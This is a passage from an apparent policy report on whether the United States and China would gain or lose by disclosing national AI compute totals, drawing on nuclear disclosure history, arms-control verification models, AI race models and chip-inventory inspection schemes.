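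The Pentagon published the number anyway that May. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was the first time the US government had revealed the current size of its arsenal, which stood at 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The Week's *Counting up the nukes* reports that some intelligence officials objected because terrorists could now calculate how little nuclear material a bomb needs, and that the administration replied that several websites already gave an average of 8.8 pounds (4 kilograms). A State Department fact sheet implied the same average, since it said that 68 tonnes of plutonium was enough for about 17,000 weapons. An average over many designs doesn't show the minimum for any one of them, or how to build a bomb that works with so little.

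The Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil* reports that independent analysts had already estimated the number of warheads at 5,100, only 13 too low. The declaration therefore confirmed a public estimate, and the main gain for a foreign government was certainty. The analysts had also understood what the official number covered, since both figures excluded about 4,500 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

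After this release, the government kept the total secret again for a while. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* quotes officials who called the 2010 disclosure a one-time decision, but also reports that the United States had retired roughly 500 warheads since then. Anyone could subtract 500 from the published 5,113 and get about 4,600. A state that has published one total must also keep later changes secret, or rivals can work out the new total.

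### Why Russia and China have not followed

The US Energy Department said in 1996 that it hoped other governments would copy its disclosures, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2010 officials particularly hoped Russia and China would. By that summer, only Britain had done so. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, found official declarations of plutonium and bomb-grade uranium from the United States and Britain but had to estimate the other weapon states' stocks.

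Like the Soviet Union, Russia never released its plutonium total, although it lifted much of the secrecy around its weapons programme in 1995, according to Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011). Outside estimates of Russia's weapon-grade plutonium are fairly close together. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow put Soviet and Russian production at about 126 tonnes, and Podvig (2008) put it at about 145. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) uses 128 tonnes.

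The estimates draw on much the same evidence, so their closeness does not prove they are accurate. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) also gives 145 tonnes, but with an error of at least 30% either way. An error of 30% is about 44 tonnes, enough for some 10,000 warheads at 4.2 kilograms each, or twice the American stockpile of 2009. An exact Russian declaration would therefore give away much more than the American one did, and Moscow loses little by keeping the uncertainty.

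China probably has a different reason. Its arsenal has always been much smaller than the American or Russian one. An exact total would show how much smaller, and a series of totals would show how fast the arsenal is growing. The Soviet Union may have had a similar reason for turning down American proposals in the 1950s and 1960s to stop producing bomb material. *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, a 1985 Scientific American article by three physicists, suggests that it refused because it had far fewer warheads than the United States at the time.

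China publishes its compute total, and its officials present it as an industrial success that puts the country second in the world. A government may be more willing to publish a total that helps it advertise growth to investors and domestic companies than one that mostly interests foreign militaries. If Beijing came to think its total mostly interested foreign militaries, it might stop publishing it.

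### Soviet plutonium in the air

In the 1980s the same physicists estimated Soviet plutonium production without any declaration, using a radioactive gas called krypton-85. The gas forms in reactor fuel as uranium atoms split, and it escapes when a plant processes the used fuel to extract plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, and krypton-85 takes about 11 years to decay by half, so it builds up in the atmosphere and spreads almost evenly around the world. Instruments in West Germany could therefore detect gas from Soviet plants.

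*Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) begins by estimating how much krypton-85 the world had ever released. It approximates the gas's average concentration in the atmosphere as rising in a straight line from zero in 1950, by 0.553 picocuries per cubic metre a year (a picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, a unit of radioactivity). That gives 18.8 picocuries per cubic metre by 1984, or about 76 million curies in the whole atmosphere. By the same approximation, about 83 million more had decayed since 1950, so the total released was almost 160 million curies.

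The physicists then subtracted the krypton released by nuclear tests and by fuel processing outside the Soviet Union. The remainder was about as much as the United States had released. Both countries' reactors produce krypton and plutonium in fairly fixed proportions, so the physicists concluded that the two plutonium stockpiles were roughly comparable.

Subtraction increased the relative error, as it does when part of a compute total is subtracted to find the rest. Suppose the world total was 160 million curies of krypton-85 and the non-Soviet part was 110 million, each with an error of 10 million. The Soviet part would be 50 million with an error of about 14 million, or 28%, compared with 6% and 9% for the other two numbers. The quality of the real measurements also varied. Von Hippel and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 50% for the 1950s, when the air still held little krypton-85, and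 5% for the 1980s.

The result was also an upper limit, because some of the Soviet krypton could have come from civilian fuel. The physicists thought this share was small, since the Soviet Union seemed to process little fuel from its power stations. The method gave no information about bomb-grade uranium, because enriching uranium releases no krypton. A state that relied more on uranium bombs could have built many without leaving this trace.

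The physicists' estimate for the United States can be partly checked against an official number, but their Soviet result can't be yet. They used the reported heat output of American reactors to estimate that the weapons stockpile held about 100 tonnes of plutonium. The official figure is 99.5 tonnes, but it covers all the government's plutonium, including lower grades, of which the article itself counts 17 tonnes, so the estimate was probably about a fifth too high. The later Soviet estimates of 126 to 145 tonnes are higher than the American stock, but they don't contradict the krypton result, because Soviet reactors were still producing plutonium faster than American ones in 1985.

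The closest equivalent for compute is an estimate that starts with the world output of the few chip manufacturers and subtracts sales to buyers that analysts can identify. Krypton was a better measure of activity because it escaped only when a plant processed fuel, whereas a sold chip may sit in a warehouse for months. But old krypton releases obscure new ones, and Glaser, Walker and Schoeppner (2015) warn in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* that the gas already in the air can make a small secret plant difficult to detect.

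### From quantity to military power

A national total is more useful to a rival that knows how to convert it into military strength, and the four cases differ widely in how well rivals could do this.

| Total | What it converts into | How steady the conversion is |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Warheads | About 4 kilograms each in the public American figures |
| Tanks | Fighting strength | Steady for each model, and the enemy can test captured ones |
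| Training compute | Model capability | The FLOP needed for a given capability fall about 3- to 6-fold a year |
| Intelligence budget | Success at spying | No known rate |

With plutonium, nearly all of the rival's uncertainty is about the total. If the 30% error for Russia is a 90% range and the average warhead needs 3.5 to 5 kilograms, then by the method used for compute in the last section, an exact Russian declaration would halve the uncertainty about how many warheads the plutonium could supply. The same kind of declaration for compute narrowed the estimate of capability by 3% or 4%, unless spies had already found out almost everything else.

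Tank totals are harder to convert into capability than plutonium totals, because a Panther was worth several older tanks. But the Allies could drive a captured Panther, fire its gun and measure its armour, and they estimated each model's production separately. Analysts can test a released AI model in a similar way. For an unreleased model, a rival has to estimate capability from compute, and the conversion rate changes every year as algorithms become more efficient. At the efficiency gains in the table, a rival using a two-year-old conversion rate will underestimate effective compute by a factor of 9 to 36.

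A compute total is still a better guide to capability than an intelligence budget. A country with 1.8 million H100e cannot exceed a certain number of FLOP in 90 days, whatever its methods, while no amount of money guarantees a well-placed spy. Two countries' compute totals at the same date are also comparable, and the fivefold gap between American and Chinese compute roughly matched the measured lag in capability. No one could make a similar prediction from two countries' spending on spies. Compute totals therefore reveal less than tank counts but more than intelligence budgets. They are somewhat closer to intelligence budgets when a rival wants to know what one country's next model can do, and closer to tank counts when it only wants to know which of two very unequal countries is ahead.

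But small errors matter more for compute than for plutonium. The 1985 article judged a check adequate if it could detect secret production of 1% of a superpower's stockpile a year. That was about a tonne of plutonium, enough for hundreds of warheads, but each side already had so many that the physicists thought it would hardly change the balance. One percent of China's official compute total for 2025 is about 16,000 H100e, or 70% of the chips in the illustrative training run of its leading lab.

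Compute totals also go out of date much sooner than plutonium totals. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years and a warhead needs about as much of it now as in the 1990s, so the American account from 1996 is still a good guide to what the country could build. China's total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 had doubled within six months, and a rival using it today would also have to work out how much more each FLOP can now achieve.

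## Whether knowing a rival's total makes a race safer or more dangerous

A government that publishes an honest compute total loses any advantage it had from its rival's wrong estimate. Suppose China had 1.2 million H100e and Washington thought it might have 3 million. American officials would learn from the declaration that their export controls were working better than they had feared, and might tighten them. If China had 3 million and Washington had assumed 1.6 million, Beijing would lose the extra time it had before Washington reacted, and American investigators would probably look harder for smugglers.

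A country that learns it had overestimated a rival's compute total might also calm down. Political scientists and AI researchers have modeled both possibilities, and their models give different answers about whether disclosure makes a race safer.

### Monitoring that shows too much

States spend heavily on weapons, although they could often agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such agreements are rare because they require monitoring. In their model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming. The two also disagree over other matters, such as territory, on which A can make concessions.

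In each round, A either makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then decides whether to spend resources trying to arm, which succeeds only some of the time. A may notice a failed attempt, and is more likely to if B is open. But openness also improves A's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors see more than the weapons they are looking for.

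Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. In a deal, A rewards B for not arming and threatens to withdraw the reward. If one ignores the small cost of waiting a round, B will not cheat secretly as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ is the chance that A notices a failed one, S is the value that the deal saves and that A can offer as a reward, G is what B would gain from the weapons, and k is the cost of an attempt. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 3, and A needs at least a 22% chance of noticing. If the weapons are worth 80 to B, the right side is 7 and A needs 67%.

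Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites can meet it unaided, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up, which adds a security requirement that the openness not give A such an advantage that it would rather attack or out-arm B than keep the deal. Suppose B can safely allow A at most a 50% chance of noticing. When the weapons are worth 40, any chance between 22% and 50% will support a deal. When they are worth 80, A needs a higher chance than B can safely allow, so no deal is possible.

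If monitoring could reveal only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Secrecy in the model is therefore not a sign of cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in their proofs that B stays closed even when A knows B is arming, because secrecy protects B's position in a conflict. They also assume that a state will reveal any fact whose disclosure helps it, with or without a treaty. China's official compute total fits this assumption because Beijing already publishes it by choice, so its publication is poor evidence that Beijing would accept monitoring it disliked.

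### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

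The usual explanation is that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, relying on a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so spies could check the limits. A reservist or an airliner could become part of a military force quickly, so limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and British ministers worried that inspections would show the French how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

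The superpowers mostly signed agreements that each could check from a distance. By Coe and Vaynman's account, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had improved. Daley recounts that in negotiations over the 1963 nuclear test ban, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

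The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, which both sides judged safe. The narrower terms may not fully explain the agreement, because the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then.

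Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But they chose the settings for their variety, and the trade-off was one of several obstacles, so the 40% does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused.

The model suggests that a state could disclose its total compute fairly safely, but that the total would do little to prove compliance. The total doesn't reveal locations or weaknesses, and it can't rule out that someone has started a forbidden training run. The trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security becomes severe inside data centres, where the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

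Outsiders can count American chips much more accurately than Chinese ones, so China would need much less help to check a cap on the American total than the United States would need to check a cap on China's. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that agreements relying on what states can observe without consent add no new threat to anyone's security. Better ways of counting Chinese chips from outside could therefore help an agreement more than requiring Beijing to declare more.

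### Racing with and without information

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is that a rival gains weapons. In a race to build a powerful new technology, the technology itself may cause a disaster if competitors skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70% probability and causes a disaster with 30%. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

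Consider two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If each knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead in capability, up to 1. A lower level would add needless risk, and a higher one would let the laggard win by dropping almost all its precautions.

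| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between two teams and find that the risk of disaster rises as the teams know more, which they call the curse of too much information. If the teams don't know even their own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

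Their result depends on the parameter values, as they acknowledge. If the enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. Most teams are then weak compared with what they could gain by skimping on safety, and a weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability will cut corners.

### When luck decides part of the race

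In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. In the later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, it only makes winning more likely:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here k is a state's score, again capability minus safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably the leader wins. With a lead of 0.3, state 1 wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

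When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less. Two close rivals that know each other's capabilities then have little reason to cut corners, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are secret, a weak state still fears that its rival is far ahead, so it keeps taking risks for longer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When m is 6, a state with a capability lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. Even in a perfectly decisive race, disclosure adds risk only if capabilities vary widely enough compared with what a state can gain by cutting corners.

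Decisiveness is expected to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942, the British and American governments could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and the work was secret. If AI follows this pattern, openness would make the race safer early on but more dangerous near the end.

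The historical cases they cite are less convincing than the mathematics. They treat the missile race of the late 1950s as a secret race in which the United States thought it was far behind, and the space race as an open one between close rivals. But both began with the same Soviet rocket in the same autumn. With hindsight, an analyst can describe almost any race as either kind. South Africa fits their theory better. It secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

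### The missile gap

Competitors who can't see each other's progress may also race against a rival who is barely competing. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The best-documented example in favor of disclosure is the "missile gap", the lead in long-range missiles that Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was gaining.

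In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies concluded that the missile programme had an extremely high priority, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. According to a CIA history (1975), "an information gap of major proportions" was central to the dispute over Soviet missile strength and lasted until late 1961.

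*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum from that May, lists what each agency had forecast a year earlier.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs, 1961 | Soviet ICBMs, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later American estimates | 10 to 25 launchers | 105 to 120 launchers |

In early September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies' estimates of the Soviet long-range missile force still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Later that month, a new estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put it at 10 to 25. Even that was probably too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues count four Soviet missiles in 1961 and 40 American ones. In October 1963, the Soviet force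 was barely half as large as the lowest forecast had predicted, according to another State Department document.

CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that Americans had compared their own planned forces with mistaken estimates of future Soviet ones. An honest Soviet declaration would have corrected those estimates, but it might not have prevented the race. CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", and blames the impression that Soviet tests and space flights made on officials and the public. The agency was defending its own work, but later events support its argument. By the time the United States learned the correct number, at the end of 1961, the government had already committed itself to a build-up. The build-up continued, and the country had more than 1,000 ICBMs by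 1965.

The true number was also bad news for the Soviet Union, which could no longer benefit from its bluff. In the race models, a state that learns it is far behind may compete less. But in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American analysts did not think that Moscow was trying to match the American missile force, but believed that it would not accept inferiority and would try to offset it by other means, such as missile defences.

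### Reciprocal warning

Some researchers apply the lesson of the missile gap to AI. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are, and that a faster race in which they could see each other's capabilities might be more stable. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could provoke an attack. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners. Knowing more about their rivals' capabilities would not solve that problem.

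Under Daley's deal, two rival states would declare large training runs in advance, giving each what he calls reciprocal warning. Both could keep developing AI, and neither would need to start an emergency mobilisation because of a rumour. He thinks the deal would appeal to both states if they expect development to continue, neither believes a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and emergency mobilisation would harm them more than secrecy would help them.

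A leader that expects winning to bring a lasting monopoly would refuse to share compute totals, since the warning would give the laggard time to respond. The laggard would welcome that warning. Agreement therefore depends mostly on whether the leader expects such a monopoly, and a report on chips can't settle that question.

A capacity total would provide only part of the warning, since it shows a build-up of chips but not the training runs.

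### The United States and China

By the arithmetic used earlier for a fivefold difference in compute, China is about seven and a half months behind the United States. The lag would be about nine months if China has 1.15 million chips at home, the lower limit of the estimate, and about six months if it has 3 million, the upper limit. Both cases also count the million or so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A true Chinese declaration would let Washington place the lag within that three-month range.

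A three-month difference in a country's lead could matter in the race models. If a country could save a year by dropping all its precautions, then in Armstrong's open race with an enmity of 1, a leader nine months ahead would choose a safety level of 0.75, for a 25% risk of disaster, and a leader six months ahead would choose 0.5, for a 50% risk. But if dropping all precautions saved less than six months, the leader could choose full safety in both cases and the declaration would change nothing. No one knows how much time dropping them would save.

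A low Chinese total would be good news for Washington, and for everyone else if Washington used its lead to be careful. The official figure for the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100e, is 11% of what the five big American technology companies own, close to the 10% at which John Moolenaar wanted to cap China. Beijing might well regret publishing a reliable total, because American officials could use it to enforce such a cap without having to estimate China's compute. A high total would bring Beijing prestige and perhaps bargaining power, and give American politicians an argument against slowing down.

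The United States would lose little by confirming its lead. If it declared 17 million H100e instead of the 14 million that outsiders attribute to the five companies, the same arithmetic would put China about eight and a half months behind, a month more than before. China already knows that it trails, and it isn't behaving like the laggard that gives up: it plans to have six times as much computing power in 2030 as it had at the end of 2025. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model in the same family, predicts that a large gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If relations are bad enough, confirming the American lead might encourage China to take more risks.

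### Where the models fit compute totals

In the race models, disclosure reveals a rival's capability. A compute total reveals only one input to capability, so declaring it usually moves two states only slightly from a race in which capabilities are secret towards one in which they are known. The states already know something about each other's capability, because each can test the AI models the other releases.

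Emery-Xu and colleagues define capability as something closer to compute, a stock of resources that depends on things like national income and military spending. Luck and skill affect what a state achieves with it. As DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-5 showed, small differences in training compute have been an unreliable guide to how capable a model is, so a small lead in chips is far from decisive. Disclosure reduces the risk in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when small leads aren't decisive. Exchanging totals therefore probably has a real but small benefit, which could reverse late in the race if both states came to believe that a few more chips would decide it.

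The worst-fitting assumption is that capability is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by saying that technology races are too short for states to expand their budgets much, but China's official total grew 2.5-fold in a year. A state that dislikes its rival's total can respond by buying more chips, as the United States did by building more missiles, and neither race model includes this. The assumption is reasonable only for a final sprint of less than about six months, because new chips take roughly that long to arrive.

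In their basic form, both race models also assume that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause harm too, the risk rises, because each state bears less of the harm from its own haste. That version is closer to the AI race, since American and Chinese developers both release new models every few months.

Finally, the models treat each state as one team. The leading American labs are probably closer to each other in capability than to any Chinese lab, and knowing a rival's strength adds most to the danger when a race is close. National totals wouldn't affect the race among American labs, because they don't show how a country's chips are divided among its labs.

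## Whether a useful total can tell a rival nothing

Exchanging national totals would probably change a race between two states only slightly, but a government could still refuse if it wanted its rival to learn nothing. Negotiators would then need a report that helps inspectors check compliance without helping the rival estimate the state's strength. If the agreement caps the total itself, any report that helps inspectors will also help the rival, though perhaps very little.

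### Useful and uninformative reports

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. A state's report is useful for this if some possible content would change the verifier's belief about compliance, and strategically uninformative if no possible content would change a rival's belief about the state's capability, timelines or military plans.

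Both definitions depend on what the report could have contained. A compute report that confirms compliance every year is useful if a violation would have produced a different report, just as a silent smoke alarm is useful because it would have sounded in a fire. If a state would declare 1.6 million H100e no matter what it owned, its declaration would reveal nothing, but it would also be useless.

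### Why a cap rules out both

Suppose the United States and China each agree to keep at most 2 million H100e on their own soil, and each government verifies the other's compliance. A report on China is useful only if it could change Washington's belief about whether China has more than 2 million. Because compute limits what China's labs can train and what its armed forces could mobilise, evidence that changes this belief will almost always change Washington's estimate of China's strength too.

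Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a total tells a rival. Suppose China either complies and has 1.6 million H100e, or doesn't comply and has 3 million, and Washington thinks there is a 30% chance of 3 million. Washington also thinks a Chinese lab has a 50% chance of matching today's best American model within six months if China has 3 million, and a 20% chance if it has 1.6 million. Its overall estimate of the chance of a match is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20%, or 29%.

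Inspectors now report whether China is over the cap. If China has 3 million, they report a violation 80% of the time. If it has 1.6 million, they report one by mistake 5% of the time. After they report a violation, the probability that China really has 3 million is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.275 = 87%

| Washington's belief | Before the report | After "within the cap" | After "over the cap" |
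|---|---|---|---|
| China is over the cap | 30% | 8% | 87% |
| A Chinese lab catches up within six months | 29% | 22% | 46% |

Each one-point change in the chance of a violation moves the chance of catching up by 0.3 points, because the chance of catching up is 50% with a violation and 20% without one. The report would reveal nothing about capability only if those two chances were equal. But then extra chips would not help a Chinese lab catch up, and Washington would have less reason to cap them.

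An exact total could, by coincidence, leave a rival's estimate unchanged. If Washington thought China might have 1 million, 2.1 million or 5 million H100e, a declaration of 2.1 million would raise its estimate by proving a violation and lower it by ruling out the worst case, and the two effects might cancel. Washington would still learn something about other questions, such as whether China could carry out a run that needs 4 million chips.

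But the rival's gain can be small. If the two chances of catching up were 23% and 20%, a reported violation would raise Washington's estimate by less than two points. The link may often be that weak, since in the earlier example of a rival that knew little else, an exact total narrowed the estimate of capability by only about 3%.

The argument applies only when the rule limits the reported quantity. If an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft treaty would, a rival can learn something about China's strength from a capacity total but almost nothing about its compliance. A training run on about 3,000 H100s could exceed that limit in four days, and both countries have hundreds of times as many.

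### Blurring the total

A state could report its total less exactly. In two papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. Suppose report B is a blurred version of report A, meaning that someone with A could produce B from it, for example by rounding the numbers or adding random errors, without learning anything more about the truth. Blackwell proved that a person who sees A can expect to do at least as well as a person who sees B, whatever decision they face and whatever they believed beforehand, because the person with A could always blur it and act on the result.

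Blurring a total therefore never makes it more useful to a verifier, and can make it less useful. The theorem applies to a single decision-maker who is free to ignore information. It doesn't show that two rivals are better off when both know more, and in some cases in the race models they aren't.

Some blurring does the verifier no harm, because it removes only distinctions that don't matter under the rule. If the verifier cares only whether China is under the 2 million H100e cap, a yes-or-no answer is enough, and it hides whether China has 1 million or 1.9 million. But adding random noise with a spread of 0.15 on the log scale used earlier would make a state with 1.6 million appear to exceed the cap about one time in 15. Publishing totals a year late would give a rival a number that is only 40% of the current one if China kept growing as it did in the year to September 2026, but the verifier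 would also learn of a violation a year late.

Blurring protects a secret best when nobody can find the same fact elsewhere. In his study of invented companies, Al Ameen replaced revealing statements with true but coarser ones. When a fact appeared in only one place in the public record, this hid it from all four language models that tried to recover it, and it took 40% less editing than deletion. But a country's compute leaves traces in sales records, customs data and satellite images. If China declared "between 1 and 3 million H100e", Washington would learn nothing, because its own range is already 1.15 to 3 million, but it also could not use the declaration to check the cap.

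Blackwell also proved the converse, that if A is at least as good as B for every decision, B must be a blurred version of A. So if neither report is a blurred version of the other, each is better for some decision. Negotiators could therefore look for a report that is better than the total for checking compliance and worse for estimating strength.

### When the rival already knows the number

A declaration reveals nothing if the rival already knows what it contains. China is close to knowing what a US declaration would contain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

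But if Beijing already knows the American total, it doesn't need a declaration to check an American cap. Similarly, in the example, if Washington is already 98% sure that China complies, it learns little when inspectors report that China is within the cap. The chance of a violation falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that a Chinese lab catches up falls from 20.6% to 20.1%. A report of a violation would still matter, but it would raise the chance of a violation only to 25%, because real violations would be rare and inspectors would sometimes report one by mistake.

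An official number can also be useful without changing anyone's beliefs. A government that knows from its spies that a rival is over the cap may not want to reveal its evidence. If the rival has signed a declaration, the government can point out that it contradicts public records without revealing what its spies found. A state that signs a false number has also broken the agreement, even if nobody finds out what it did with the extra chips.

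Outsiders do not already know China's total. The example cap of 2 million falls well within the range of outside estimates, so an accurate declaration would change Washington's beliefs about both compliance and strength.

### Checking that records match

Inspectors could compare a state's chip inventory with sales records and report only whether the two match. Nobody could work out that result from the total alone, so it is not a less precise version of the total. It is more useful than the total for catching a false inventory, but less useful for estimating the state's strength.

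*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which states would supply the necessary records. They would notify an international organisation of the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only in certain places, such as factories, storage sites and data centres. Verification would mainly be used to detect large numbers of chips that were at undeclared locations or lacked the required design features.

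Inspectors could detect undeclared chips by checking a sample. Suppose China had 1.6 million H100e, all of them H100s for simplicity, and left 10,000 chips out of its inventory. If inspectors drew 500 chips at random from complete sales records and asked to see each one, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one chip missing from the inventory. They would learn only about those 500 chips and would not need to publish the total.

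Honest mistakes would make this harder. If 2% of the records were wrong because of broken chips, resales or typing errors, a sample of 500 would contain about ten mismatches even if China had hidden nothing. The 10,000 hidden chips would add about three, which is no more than the normal variation between samples. Inspectors would have to investigate each mismatch or check about 5,000 chips to detect the hidden ones.

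A check of this kind also reveals more when it is more convincing. Washington can ask Nvidia and AMD what they sold to China. If inspectors found that China's inventory matched those sales, Washington could add them up and know that part of China's total with more confidence. Huawei's sales records are in China. If they matched a Chinese inventory, Washington would learn little, but the match would also prove little because Beijing could alter both.

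Smuggled chips may appear in manufacturers' records as sales to Malaysia or Singapore, so China's inventory could match its recorded imports and still omit them. Inspectors would need to trace chips worldwide, including the millions that have no well-identified owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones.

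A match also can't show that a country is within a cap, because an honest inventory can contain any number of chips. A match is useful for a rule that requires complete declarations. The check can still give a rival some information, since a mismatch would make it suspect hidden chips and perhaps a military programme. But only a state whose records don't match would face that suspicion, so an honest state with good records has little to fear.

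Inspectors could do the same for how chips are used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre's network that captures the traffic and stores a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone changes the data. Inspectors could later check whether the operator's declared workloads match the fingerprints. The proposal explicitly leaves out the problem of undeclared data centres.

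A reader raised the same problem about *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a system for rival states. The reader pointed out that both sides would still need chip tracking they trust, because a government and its companies could build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The writer agreed and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

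Baker and colleagues suggest another source of evidence that normally reveals no numbers: narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes for AI staff. A person who knows of a hidden data centre could report it, while an honest state would have nothing to disclose. Such a programme would need little new technology, but its success would depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A lack of reports would be weaker evidence of compliance in a country where reporting the government is dangerous.

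### Leaving the total with an international body

The argument about the cap assumed that the verifier and the rival are the same government. An agreement could separate the two roles by giving each country's total to an international body that publishes only whether the country complies. Daley describes a secretariat governed jointly by the two states. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy.

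A published finding would still inform the rival. If the body reported that China was within the 2 million cap, Washington would change its beliefs just as it does in the table, but it would not learn whether China had 1 million or 1.9 million. A cap that falls each year would reveal more, because each finding of compliance would set a lower upper limit on China's total.

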